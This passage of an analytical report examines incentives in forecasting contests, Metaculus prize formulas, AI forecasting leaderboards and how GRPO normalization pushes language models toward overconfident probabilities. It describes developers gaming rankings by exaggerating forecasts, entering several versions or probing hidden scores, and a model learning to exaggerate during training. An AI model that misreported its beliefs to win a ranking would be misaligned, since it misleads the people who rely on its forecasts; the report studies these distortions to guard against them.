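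An organiser can get a similar result by adding random noise to each entrant's total and giving the prize to whoever then ranks highest. Frongillo and colleagues prove that this also keeps reports close to beliefs, and it may be easier to explain to entrants than a table of exponentials. They add that making η even smaller than accurate selection requires would discourage entrants from spending time modelling their rivals, but nobody yet knows how small it must be to stop them.

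### Learning from self-interested experts

Computer scientists already knew the exponential formula as Multiplicative Weights, a method for learning whose advice to follow. In each round, several experts make forecasts, and the algorithm adopts one of their forecasts before the outcome is revealed. The algorithm's regret is the best expert's total score minus its own. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

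The usual theory measures the algorithm's performance against the experts' reports, but experts who want the algorithm to choose them may misreport. Earlier work assumed that experts care only about the next round. Frongillo and colleagues let them care about any future rounds, and measure regret against what the experts actually believe. Multiplicative Weights still has no regret, because the reports stay close to the beliefs. With 100 experts and a million rounds, their bound on regret is about 0.014 points per round.

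Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, achieve this with exact honesty by adapting I-ELF. Before each round, their algorithm picks one expert at random for every past round and gives that expert a penalty point with probability

½ + ¼ × loss

where the loss is between 0 and 1 and measures how bad the expert's forecast was in that round. The algorithm then follows the expert with the fewest penalty points. A better report lowers an expert's own risk of a penalty and doesn't affect anyone else's, so honesty is strictly optimal if the rounds are unrelated.

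Exact honesty again requires more data. The regret bound of Komiyama and colleagues grows roughly with the square root of the product of the number of experts and the number of rounds. To reach a given average regret, the number of rounds must therefore grow about in proportion to the number of experts, rather than to its logarithm. They suspect that any exactly truthful method needs this many rounds, but have not proved it.

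### How Metaculus divides its prizes

An organiser can also avoid a single prize altogether. Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked tournament entrants by the sum of their Peer scores. A Peer score is 100 times a relative score built on the logarithmic rule, averaged over the time that the question is open. Someone who skips a question gets zero for it, and questions that are closely related to others may count for less. If T is an entrant's total, the formula is

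prize = pool × max(T, 0)² / sum of max(T, 0)² over all entrants

Metaculus then cancels prizes below $50 and gives the money to higher scorers. It describes the method as "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions.

The total is a proper score, but its square is not. If we ignore the cut-off and treat the denominator as fixed, the expected prize is proportional to

(expected total)² + variance of the total

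so entrants gain from variance as well as from accuracy. Suppose an entrant averages 20 points per question with a standard deviation of 60. Over 30 independent questions, variance accounts for 23% of this sum, and over 300 questions for only 3%. This supports Metaculus's claim for entrants who expect to finish well above zero. It doesn't help an average forecaster, whose expected total is zero however many questions there are and whose prize depends entirely on variance.

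Suppose one question is left, a forecaster believes 0.8, and all the others report 0.6. If the forecaster has 600 points, their best report is about 0.83, which raises the expected square of their total by less than 0.1% compared with reporting 0.8. If they have 100 points, their best report is 0.999, the highest probability Metaculus allows, and the expected square rises by 36%. They lose all 100 points if the event doesn't happen, but the cut-off at zero means they can't lose more. The $50 minimum has a similar effect at higher scores. In a $5,000 pool, an entrant whose formula share is just below 1% gets nothing, and so has a reason to gamble.

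The denominator has the opposite effect on a dominant entrant, who can win at most the whole pool. If rivals' totals are fixed, each extra point adds more to an entrant's payout than the one before until the entrant's share reaches a quarter of the pool, and less after that. Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, which announced the formula, includes an example that shows both effects. Three forecasters with totals of 1,200, 600 and 300 divide $1,000, and two with negative totals get nothing. The table adds what they would receive if the prize were proportional to the positive totals.

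| Total | Prize by squared total | Prize by total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | $762 | $571 |
| 600 | $190 | $286 |
| 300 | $48 | $143 |

The squared formula gives small winners a reason to exaggerate and a dominant leader a reason to hedge. If the person with 300 points bet all of them on a coin toss, their expected prize would rise from $48 to $83. If the leader bet 600 points on one, the leader's expected prize would fall from $762 to $661.

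Metaculus chose to square Peer scores when dividing prizes after testing alternatives on past tournaments. Sylvain reports in *New Tournament Scoring* that payment in proportion to total score gave everyone a very small part of the pool. The previous system gave the top forecaster 41% of the pool on average, and sometimes more than 90%. Squaring Peer scores would have given the top forecaster 21% and the top ten a combined 73%. Squaring also leaves prizes unchanged when the organiser adds an easy question that everyone answers identically.

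The previous system used an exponential formula much like that of Frongillo and colleagues, but to divide money instead of drawing a winner. Sylvain objects that with enough questions it gives the whole pool to one person, though the same property makes it a good way to select a winner. Its incentives were also worse, because the honesty bound holds only for a bounded score and a small η. The exponential of a logarithmic score is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, which is the linear score. A small entrant who wanted the most money on average therefore had a reason to report near-certainty.

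### Paying for points or for places

Paying forecasters a fixed fee plus a fixed rate per point of relative score keeps honesty optimal, but the prizes can't differ much if no one can end up owing money. As in the ELF lottery, $10,000 shared among 100 entrants allows at most $100 per point of average relative score, so an excellent forecaster with a lead of 0.02 earns $102 and an average one earns $100. Rewarding the best forecasters more requires a payout that rises faster above some score, which gives someone a reason to gamble.

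Splitting the prize pool into small ELF lotteries, one for each question, would keep honesty optimal and spread the money among more people. Giving a prize for the top score on each question would be worse than offering one large prize, because every question would become a winner-take-all contest.

Prizes that fall gradually with rank resemble Metaculus's formula, but they don't depend on the margins between scores. On one Metaculus leaderboard, the top entrant scored 12% more than the runner-up and won 25% more, $4,477 against $3,572. If the two had finished almost level, Metaculus's formula would have given them almost equal prizes, while prizes set by rank would have given the leader the full difference between first and second prize.

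Uncertainty about rivals' totals smooths out these steps, but the payout still doesn't rise in a straight line with points. Suppose the totals of 100 entrants are normally distributed with a standard deviation of five points, and each entrant earns $1 for every rival they beat. An extra point is worth about $8 to someone in the middle of the field but only about $1 to someone ten points above or below the middle. This gives entrants who are ahead a reason to protect their position and those who are behind a reason to gamble.

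All of these schemes need a rule against multiple entries. Under the squared formula, someone with two accounts could make opposite bets, collect the prize on the winning account and ignore the negative total on the losing one. Metaculus voids every entry of anyone who enters more than once.

### Hiding the standings

Monroe and colleagues recommend limiting what a leaderboard reveals, because entrants misreport most when they know they are far ahead or far behind. In the earlier example, an entrant who trailed by 0.2 points with ten questions left raised their chance of winning from zero to 15% by reporting 0.8 instead of an honest 0.7.

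Now suppose the entrant knows only that they are equally likely to be 0.2 points ahead or 0.2 behind, and the rival is honest. If the entrant is honest too, they win whenever they are ahead, which is half the time. If they report 0.8, they still win 15% of the time from behind, but only 65% of the time from in front. The gamble that was their only hope when they knew they were behind now lowers their overall chance of winning from 50% to 40%.

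Hidden standings are less useful when entrants already know how they compare. A forecaster who is confident of being the best still has a reason to hedge, and one of several hundred equally skilled entrants still has to beat the luckiest of the others. In forecasting tournaments, entrants can calculate their own scores once the outcomes are public, so the organiser must also keep rivals' reports secret to hide their relative position. Metaculus hides the community forecast at the start of many tournament questions, mainly to stop people from copying it, but this also makes it harder to hedge towards the crowd or deliberately move away from it.

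If everyone submits all their forecasts before any question resolves, there are no standings to hide. In the *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, forecasts made after the January deadline affect only the site's general leaderboards. The drawback is that the prize gives entrants no reason to update their forecasts when news arrives. The Metaculus Cup instead releases new questions every week for four months, so entrants can see how they are doing during the contest.

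A single deadline stops forecasters only from misreporting in response to the scores so far. Kupyn, Stein-Perlman and Landgraf all planned their strategies before they had any points.

### Scoring against the other entrants

Srinivasan and colleagues' deterministic design, WOMAC ("Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd"), scores entrants against estimated probabilities instead of outcomes. For each entrant and question, it uses the outcomes of the other questions to estimate how best to combine the other entrants' forecasts, then scores the entrant by their distance from that combination. In a simple version, the combination is the average forecast of the most accurate entrants.

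Suppose an event with a true probability of 0.05 happens. A forecaster who reported 0.06 gets a quadratic score of only 0.12 against the outcome, but almost 1 against a reference of 0.04. In tests on real forecasting data, Srinivasan and colleagues found that WOMAC predicted entrants' scores and ranks on new questions better than the usual scoring did.

However, it rewards agreement with the best of the crowd. An entrant who believes the probability is 0.8 but expects the reference to be 0.6 gets the best expected score by reporting 0.6, so someone with good evidence that the others lack has a reason to leave it out of their forecast.

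The table compares the designs. The question counts are upper bounds on how many questions a contest with 100 entrants needs to give the best forecaster a 95% chance of coming first, if that forecaster leads every rival by 0.1 points per question. They assume independent questions.

| Design | Honesty guarantee | Accuracy of selection | Questions needed | Practical cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total wins | None in general | High if reports are honest | 1,500 if honest | Rewards gambling and hedging |
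| Highest total wins, standings hidden | None, but weaker incentives between equals | High if reports are honest | 1,500 if honest | Less feedback and publicity |
| ELF | Exact | Very low: at most a 2% chance for anyone | No number is enough | The top scorer usually loses |
| I-ELF | Exact for unrelated questions | High only in very long contests | 440,000 | Random winner |
| Exponential selection | Within 4η of beliefs for unrelated questions | High in long contests | 166,000 | Random winner; the organiser must choose η |
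| Fixed fee plus a rate per point | Exact for entrants who want the most money on average | Ranks by total score | 1,500 | Very small differences in pay |
| Metaculus's squared totals | Approximate for entrants well above zero in long contests | Ranks by total score | 1,500 if honest | Rewards gambling near the cut-off |
| Prizes by rank | None in general | Ranks by total score | 1,500 if honest | Tiny leads can decide large prizes |
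| WOMAC | None proved | Better than total score in tests | Unknown | Complex; may penalise rare knowledge |

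## Leaderboards and tournaments for AI forecasters

AI systems now enter forecasting contests much like those for people. Most of these systems combine a large language model, such as GPT or Claude, with software that searches the news and merges several forecasts into one.

The prospect of a high rank need not influence the probability a language model gives, and the model may have no information that it has rivals. The prompt that Metaculus gives its own bots describes the model as a professional forecaster interviewing for a job, but doesn't mention other entrants or a leaderboard. The incentive to misreport can still affect forecasts through people, because developers decide what their systems submit and which versions to enter, and customers and funders decide which systems to use.

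### How the main leaderboards work

Metaculus has held tournaments for bots since July 2024. They are now part of its FutureEval programme, for which Metaculus (2026) announced $175,000 a year in prizes. The main tournament runs three times a year, with $50,000 in prizes and 300 to 500 questions. Metaculus also runs two-week contests called MiniBench, each with about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes. The rules in Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* prohibit anyone from helping a bot with its forecasts and limit each user to one prize-eligible bot.

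The ranking depends on the total spot peer score, a peer score based only on the forecast standing when each question closes. Metaculus gives some questions less weight when their outcomes may be correlated.

In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots competed on 297 questions. GreeneiBot2 came first with 5,442 points, and Preseen-Atlas was second with 5,293. Their average scores per question were 18.9 and 18.3. Metaculus gives 95% confidence intervals of about 15 to 23 and 14 to 23, so the result doesn't show which bot is the better forecaster.

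Ten professional human forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of the questions the bots answered. Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. The Pros' combined forecast beat the ten best bots' combined forecast by 1.25 points per question, though the interval for that difference included zero. The Pros scored higher on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Counting wins would have made the Pros look far superior even though the average scores were close.

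The gap was even smaller in the summer, when 274 bots took part. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pros led by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points per question. Four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot, compared with nine in the spring.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has two kinds of question. A program generates dataset questions from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia, and market questions come from prediction platforms. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which the institute published in July 2026, reports that the leading AI system came from Cassi AI. The accuracy of that system and of entries from xAI and Google DeepMind was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. A new entry appears in the main table after 50 days, but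 it can appear in a preliminary table after about ten days, once at least 225 dataset questions have resolved.

The comparison with humans is indirect, because superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024. The organisers adjust everyone's scores for the difficulty of their questions. Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that this is an extrapolation, not a head-to-head contest. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute also accepts that the extrapolation grows less reliable over time, and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

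ForecastBench reports accuracy as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

100 × (1 − √average Brier loss)

On the index, someone who always reports 0.5 gets 50, and someone with perfect foresight gets 100. A reader pointed out that for a single question the index reduces to 100 × (1 − |report − outcome|), which is the linear score and therefore not proper. The Forecasting Research Institute conceded that it had been wrong to call the index proper, but explained that the ranking is unaffected. Taking the square root of everyone's average loss doesn't change their order, so an entrant who wants to come first has the same incentives as under the Brier loss.

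Entrants can easily avoid a poor score on market questions by copying the market price, which adds no information. *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis of ForecastBench's data and code, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse on these questions than the price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

The same analysis shows that the overall score gives equal weight to the two kinds of question. For the superforecasters, 57 market questions counted as much as 521 dataset questions, so each market question had about nine times the influence of a dataset question. Much of the luck in an overall score based on several hundred questions can therefore come from a few dozen of them.

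Prophet Arena, a University of Chicago project, uses the Brier score by default. It also estimates the average return from betting the same budget on every event, guided only by the model's probabilities, according to its *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets*. The University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* describes one case in which OpenAI's o3-mini gave Toronto's football club a 30% chance of winning when the market gave it 11%. Toronto won, and the bet returned nine times the stake.

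Over 100 events, that one win would add 0.09 to the average return, where 1 means breaking even. The same forecast would improve the average Brier score by only 0.003 compared with copying the market. A ranking by returns is therefore much more sensitive to a few long shots, and it gives a developer who wants first place more reason to gamble.

### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. The Cup is a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, most of whom had previously been human. Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, built the winning bot and estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting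 on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI took the top two places.

Neither report gives the winning margin. On 20 August, about two weeks before the end, an account called laertes led one called benshindel, 660.6 points to 620.6, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). It isn't clear whether laertes is Liang's bot, and the gap may have changed by the end.

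A single question can produce a 40-point lead. If an event happens after one entrant gave it a 90% chance and another gave it 60% for as long as the question was open, their scores differ by about 40 points. A Cup has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. If scores vary between questions as much as GreeneiBot2's did in the spring bot tournament, luck alone would give a fifty-question total a standard deviation of about 230 points. Some of that luck affects both entrants in the same way, but 40 points would still be a small lead.

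The Cup result is therefore better evidence that several AI systems forecast about as well as strong human entrants than that Liang's bot is the best of them. The human entrants are not necessarily the best human forecasters, and the Pros' narrow lead in FutureEval suggests that AI had not clearly overtaken the best.

Metaculus invites developers to test their bots against people in the Cup, but bots are not eligible for its prizes, so Liang's bot could not win any of the $5,000. The win still brought him international press coverage, and reporters noted that he had beaten four startups with more than $15 million in combined funding.

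### Tuning forecasts for rank

A developer can misreport more systematically than a human forecaster. A person exaggerating by hand must decide how to adjust each forecast, but a developer can apply one formula to all of a model's forecasts. For example, raising the odds to the power 1.5 turns a forecast of 0.8 into 0.89 and a forecast of 0.2 into 0.11. The developer could choose the exponent that gives the best average score on past questions, or the one whose forecasts most often finish first in simulated contests, as Landgraf did with his basketball entries.

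Many developers already adjust their models' forecasts, but the evidence suggests they do so to improve accuracy. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that a standard recalibration method, which scales the log odds and can also shift them, improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Metaculus also found that, among prize winners in autumn 2025, setting upper and lower limits on forecasts was the practice most strongly correlated with a better result (0.48).

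Such limits make an entry less risky. Under the logarithmic rule, a bot that reports 0.95 instead of 0.99 scores about 4 points lower if the event happens and about 161 points higher if it doesn't. This raises the expected score if the true probability is below about 97.5%. A developer whose model is too confident should therefore impose a limit even with no rivals. A developer whose model is well calibrated might impose one to protect a lead, but the correlation isn't evidence for one motive over the other.

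Metaculus's *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* compares 48 developers' survey answers with their bots' average scores in spring 2026. The comparison can show which methods are associated with accuracy, but not whether any developer gave up accuracy for a better chance of first place. There seems to be no published case of an AI forecaster's developer admitting to this, and no study that measures how often it happens.

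Misreporting by developers of AI forecasters should be easier to investigate than misreporting by human forecasters. A researcher can compare the probability a model produces with the one its developer submits, but can't directly observe what a person believes. Metaculus requires developers to share either their code or a description of how their bot works, and some bots are fully open source.

The prize money gives a strong bot little reason to gamble. If Metaculus still divides its pool in proportion to squared total scores, as it did in 2024, variance would account for only about 1% of the expected squared total of a bot with GreeneiBot2's average and spread of scores. For a bot near the middle of the table, variance would account for nearly all of it, but the expected prize is small.

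Publicity depends much more on rank. The 2025 forecasting contest run by Astral Codex Ten and Metaculus had 2,975 participants, and the winners Alexander named received about $100 each. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026), he also offered to profile the people who came second to fifth and the makers of the two best bots, GreeneiBot2 and a Metaculus bot, which came ninth and eleventh. That attention could be worth far more than the prize to a startup looking for customers.

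### Entering several versions

A developer can also benefit from luck without changing any forecast. If they enter several versions of a system and publicise the best, its score will tend to overstate its skill, which is an example of the winner's curse. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, which ranks chat models by people's votes between pairs of answers. It found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the scores they liked, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their luck was independent, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations above their true level.

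That study concerns votes on chat answers, not probability forecasts, and there seems to be no equivalent study of forecasting leaderboards. But these leaderboards do include multiple entries from the same developer. In July 2026, for example, three systems from the company Torchcast held the top places in ForecastBench's preliminary table. ForecastBench also accepts anonymous entries, which its main table hides by default. An anonymous team can presumably take credit for a good result and say nothing about a bad one, but nobody has shown that any team has done so.

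Metaculus's limit of one eligible bot per user removes most of the financial reason to enter duplicates, but one company can still have several entries in the standings. Two bots named after the startup Preseen, Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut, came second and fifth in spring 2026. Suppose a company enters two equally good bots and each average score has a standard error of 2.4 points, about the same as Preseen-Atlas's. If their luck is independent, the higher score will overstate the bots' skill by about 1.4 points on average. With three bots, the highest score will overstate it by about 2 points. First and second place were only 0.6 points apart that spring. Bots from one company probably use similar models and sources, so they would share some luck and the advantage would be smaller.

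The advantage can be larger if the developer makes the versions differ on purpose. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that correlated questions can put a gambler at the top of a ranking. ForecastBench's dataset questions include share prices, many of which rise and fall together. Suppose 50 of 225 questions ask whether shares will rise, and the honest probability is 0.5 for each. In the extreme case, all the shares move in the same direction. A developer submits one version that reports 0.6 on all 50 and another that reports 0.4.

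One of these is sure to gain 0.09 points on every share question, or 0.02 on average over all 225. If an honest entry has a Brier loss of 0.10 and an index of 68.4, the lucky version has an index of 71.7 and the unlucky one 64.7. By comparison, Kučinskas and colleagues reported scores of 70.6 for superforecasters and 67.9 for the best models at the time. Real shares are only partly correlated, so the effect would usually be smaller. A longer record would also average out the luck of any one period, so a preliminary table is more exposed to this strategy than one covering many rounds.

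Testing versions privately on past questions is less of a problem. According to the Hindustan Times, developers can restrict a bot to old information and rerun it as often as they like on questions that have since resolved. The winner's curse inflates the best version's test results, but not its score in a live contest if the developer enters only that version.

Feedback during a contest weakens this protection. In Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, open from September to November 2026, teams submit code that predicts whether an AI system answered a test question correctly. The organisers score each submission with the Brier score and return the result. Top teams present their methods and become named authors on a paper, so rank matters even without a cash prize. A team could submit many small variations and keep whichever scored best on the hidden answers, although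 the organisers plan to review the top entries by hand.

### Adopting whatever ranks first

Selection could cause the distortion even if no developer cares about rank or means to exaggerate. Suppose users always adopt the winner and developers copy its methods. If a bot wins because of a lucky overconfident forecast, its overconfidence will spread. In Aldous's simulations, the most likely winner was a forecaster with a moderate error, so repeatedly copying winners might not lead to the most accurate method.

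There is good evidence that people use AI forecasts and pay attention to rankings, but little evidence that they choose a forecaster because it ranks first. Toby Shevlane, a cofounder of the startup Mantic, told the Hürriyet Daily News that customers already use Mantic's forecasts in trading decisions. Mantic's system came fourth in the spring bot tournament. The article mentions the Metaculus Cup, but doesn't report that any customer relied on it.

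In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander gives ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup as examples of traditional questions on which AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans. This claim is about AI forecasters as a group, so it would not be much weaker if a different bot had won the Cup.

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, did not closely follow the rankings when it chose AI forecasters to compare with experts in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). It included Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, but not GreeneiBot2, the winner of the spring tournament. FutureSearch's bot had come 41st because it answered only 51 questions, although its average score would have put it in the top five. Metaculus ranks bots by total score partly because a high average on few questions may be luck, but a user who looks only at the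 total could mistake a bot that answered few questions for a poor forecaster.

Developers study one another's methods. Metaculus requires prize winners to answer a survey, and it publishes advice from bot makers. But when it described how GreeneiBot2 works, it said it was not claiming that any part of the description explained the bot's success. This warning is sensible, because a design that wins once may contain features that had no effect or even hurt its performance.

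### Where the incentive is weak

The incentive to exaggerate arguably matters less for AI leaderboards than for one-off human contests. Exaggerating is less useful when forecasters are scored on hundreds of independent questions. If organisers publish average scores with confidence intervals, readers can see that the top few entries are practically tied and have less reason to reward whichever happens to be first. Without a cash prize, a developer who wants to know how good their system is has no reason to distort its forecasts.

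The table compares four leaderboards by these conditions.

| Leaderboard | Questions | Scores beside the ranks | Cash prize for AI entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus's comparison of its own bots | 327 | Averages with intervals | None |
| Metaculus's main bot tournament | 297 in spring 2026 | Totals, and averages with intervals | $50,000 |
| Metaculus Cup | About 50 | Totals | None |
| ForecastBench | At least 225 for a preliminary rank | Brier Index with intervals | None advertised |

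Metaculus's comparison of its own bots meets all three conditions. It runs 65 bots with the same prompt to compare the underlying models, so no outside developer can tune an entry. In spring 2026, the bot using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came first with an average of 11.3, ahead of the one using its successor, GPT-5.2, with 8.6. The difference could easily be luck, because the intervals, about 7 to 15 and 5 to 12, overlap heavily. The order alone is therefore weak evidence that the older model forecasts better.

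ForecastBench comes close to the favourable case, but its market questions are fewer and carry half the weight, and one team can have several entries. The main bot tournament has enough questions and publishes the averages, but it offers substantial prizes. The Metaculus Cup offers bots no money but has too few questions to separate the leaders. Prophet Arena also fits the favourable case fairly well, because its default ranking uses a proper average score and it advertises no prize, unless users focus more on its betting returns.

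None of these leaderboards can remove the publicity that comes with first place, and confidence intervals help only if readers look at them. Organisers could reduce the remaining incentive to exaggerate by listing each developer's entries together and giving statistically tied entries the same rank. Neither change would stop a model from learning to exaggerate during training. This can happen under training methods that score a model's answers relative to one another, even if nobody wants the model to win a contest.

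## How group-normalized reinforcement learning makes a model overconfident

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers a question, a program scores the answer, and the training method makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. To train a good forecaster, a developer can use events whose outcomes the developer knows but the model does not, with a proper score as the reward. The model should then learn to report honest probabilities, because those earn the highest average score. However, a popular training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), first compares the model's answers with one another instead of using the scores directly. One step of that comparison rewards exaggeration much as a winner-take-all contest does.

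### From scores to advantages

For a single forecasting question, GRPO works as follows:

1. The model answers the question G times. It chooses its words partly at random, so it may report 0.7 in one answer and 0.9 in another.
2. A program scores all G reports against the same outcome.
3. The method subtracts the group's average score from each score.
4. It divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This step is called standard-deviation normalization.
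5. The result is the answer's advantage. A positive advantage makes every word of the answer more likely, including the reasoning before the report, and a negative one makes every word less likely. A larger advantage has a stronger effect.

If rᵢ is the score of answer i, the formula is

advantage = (rᵢ − average of r) / (standard deviation of r + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero when all the scores are equal.

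Subtracting the average makes training more efficient because it shows whether an answer is better than the model's usual answer to that question. A score of 0.7 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. Dividing puts the scores for every question on the same scale, however much they vary.

The table shows what each step does when an event has a probability of 0.7 and the model's three answers report 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The answers are scored by the quadratic rule, and the averages weight the two outcomes by their probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3.

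| Report | Score minus average: event happens | Event does not happen | On average | After division: event happens | Event does not happen | On average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.133 | +0.267 | −0.013 | −1.34 | +1.16 | −0.59 |
| 0.7 (honest) | +0.027 | +0.027 | +0.027 | +0.27 | +0.12 | +0.22 |
| 0.9 | +0.107 | −0.293 | −0.013 | +1.07 | −1.28 | +0.36 |

Before the division, the honest report has the highest average advantage, and the other two are equally bad. After the division, the report of 0.9 has the highest average advantage.

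### Why subtracting the average is harmless

An answer's score minus the group's average equals

((G − 1)/G) × (own score − average score of the others)

The second factor is the relative score, which keeps honest reports optimal.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) make the same point in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* using the true advantage, which is a report's expected score minus the expected score of the model's answers in general. They prove that subtracting the group's average gives (G − 1)/G times the true advantage, on average over the outcomes and the other answers, where G is the number of answers in the group. The factor is 3/4 with four answers and 15/16 with 16, so the subtraction only makes each training step slightly smaller and doesn't change its average direction.

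### Why dividing is not

The standard deviation depends on the outcome. In the table above, the three scores have a standard deviation of about 0.10 if the event happens and 0.23 if it does not. Dividing by these numbers makes a point of score count 2.3 times as much when the event happens. An earlier section showed, for skill scores, that a proper score stops encouraging honesty if its weight depends on the outcome. With these weights, the formula in that section gives a best report of about 0.84 for someone who believes the probability is 0.7.

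Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate general formula. Let σ₁ be the typical standard deviation of a group's scores if the event happens, and σ₀ if it does not. When the event has probability p, the expected advantage of a report is roughly

p × (score if it happens − μ₁)/(σ₁ + ε) + (1 − p) × (score if it does not − μ₀)/(σ₀ + ε)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average scores of the model's answers under each outcome. Without the two denominators, this would be the true advantage.

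When most of a model's reports are above one half, σ₀ is usually larger than σ₁. Confident reports all score well if the event happens, so their scores are close together, but the scores differ a lot if it doesn't happen. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore enlarges the small gains from exaggerating and shrinks the large losses.

Bereket and Leskovec also calculated advantages numerically for an event with a probability of 0.7 and groups of 1,000 answers. When the model's reports were spread evenly over the whole range, the division caused little distortion because the two standard deviations were about equal. When the reports were concentrated around 0.7, GRPO overestimated the advantage of overconfident reports. It overestimated it even more when nearly all the reports were close to 1, so the distortion grows as the model becomes more confident.

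*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes. In a very large group, the update pushes the model towards distorted probabilities, which equal each outcome's true probability divided by its σ + ε, rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the standard deviations of their scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The distorted probabilities are about 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13, which exaggerate the favourite's chance. If the standard deviations were 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the distorted probabilities would be about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, and the favourite would no longer be first. Ye and colleagues stress that dividing by the standard deviation can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes. They prove that it sharpens the forecast whenever the more likely outcomes have the smaller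 standard deviations.

### Two answers

With only two answers, dividing by the standard deviation removes the margin completely. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, each lies |r₁ − r₂|/2 from their average, and their standard deviation is also |r₁ − r₂|/2. Ignoring ε, the better answer gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one gets −1, however close the scores are. (Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which gives ±0.71.) Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) also observe, in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, that normalization with two samples keeps only the sign of r₁ − r₂.

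Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7 and the model reports 0.7 in one answer and 0.9 in the other. If the event happens, the quadratic scores are 0.91 and 0.99, so the exaggerated report wins by 0.08. If it does not, they are 0.51 and 0.19, so the honest report wins by 0.32. The honest report is better on average by

0.3 × 0.32 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.04

Without division, the honest report's advantage averages +0.02, half of that margin, so training makes that report more likely. With division, its advantage is +1 only 30% of the time and −1 the other 70%, an average of −0.4. Training then makes the honest report less likely and the report of 0.9 more likely.

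This is the one-question contest between two forecasters from the beginning of this report, with a prize for the winner and a penalty for the loser. As in that contest, switching to another strictly proper scoring rule would not help.

The same thing happens in larger groups if the answers contain only two different reports. If 12 of 16 answers report 0.7 and four report 0.9, each 0.9 answer gets about +1.73 when the event happens and −1.73 when it does not. These values depend on how many answers gave each report, not on how far apart the scores were.

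### Answers that are close together

A model's answers to the same question are often similar, especially late in training. When they are similar, the advantage takes a simple form for any group size. The following derivation uses GRPO's published formula and is not an experimental finding.

Suppose all the reports lie close to some number c, and answer i reports c + dᵢ. Over such a short range, a smooth score is almost a straight line:

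score ≈ constant + a₁dᵢ if the event happens

score ≈ constant − a₀dᵢ if it does not

Here a₁ and a₀ are positive and measure how steeply the score changes with the report. For the quadratic score, a₁ is 2(1 − c) and a₀ is 2c.

If the event happens, subtracting the average score leaves a₁ times the difference between dᵢ and the average d. The standard deviation of the scores is a₁ times the standard deviation of the reports. Dividing one by the other cancels a₁ and leaves

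zᵢ = (dᵢ − average of d) / (standard deviation of d)

which is how many standard deviations the report lies above the group's average report. If the event does not happen, a₀ cancels in the same way and leaves −zᵢ. The expected advantage is therefore

p × zᵢ − (1 − p) × zᵢ = (2p − 1)zᵢ

Neither c nor the scoring rule appears in the result. The update favours reports below the group's average if p is below one half, and reports above it if p is above one half, even when that average is already too high. The reports therefore move towards whichever of 0 or 1 is nearer to the true probability, unless that probability is exactly one half. The factor 2p − 1 is also the slope of the expected linear score, so the division in effect replaces a proper score with the linear one.

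Without the division, the expected advantage under the quadratic score would be

2(p − c) × (dᵢ − average of d)

This pushes the reports toward p and stops when c equals p. If an event has a probability of 0.7, reports clustered around 0.9 would fall back toward 0.7 without the division, but they keep rising with it.

The same result explains how the distorted target moves during training. For any smooth proper score, a₀/a₁ equals c/(1 − c), because a forecaster who believes c must have no reason to move away from it. In a tight cluster, the odds of the target are therefore

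p/(1 − p) × c/(1 − c)

If p is 0.7 and the model's reports are centred on 0.7, the target is about 0.84. When the reports reach 0.84, the target is about 0.93, and so on. As Ye and colleagues warn, the target can be too moderate at first. If the reports start around 0.2, the target is only 0.37. But when the reports reach 0.37, the target is 0.58, and it later passes 0.7.

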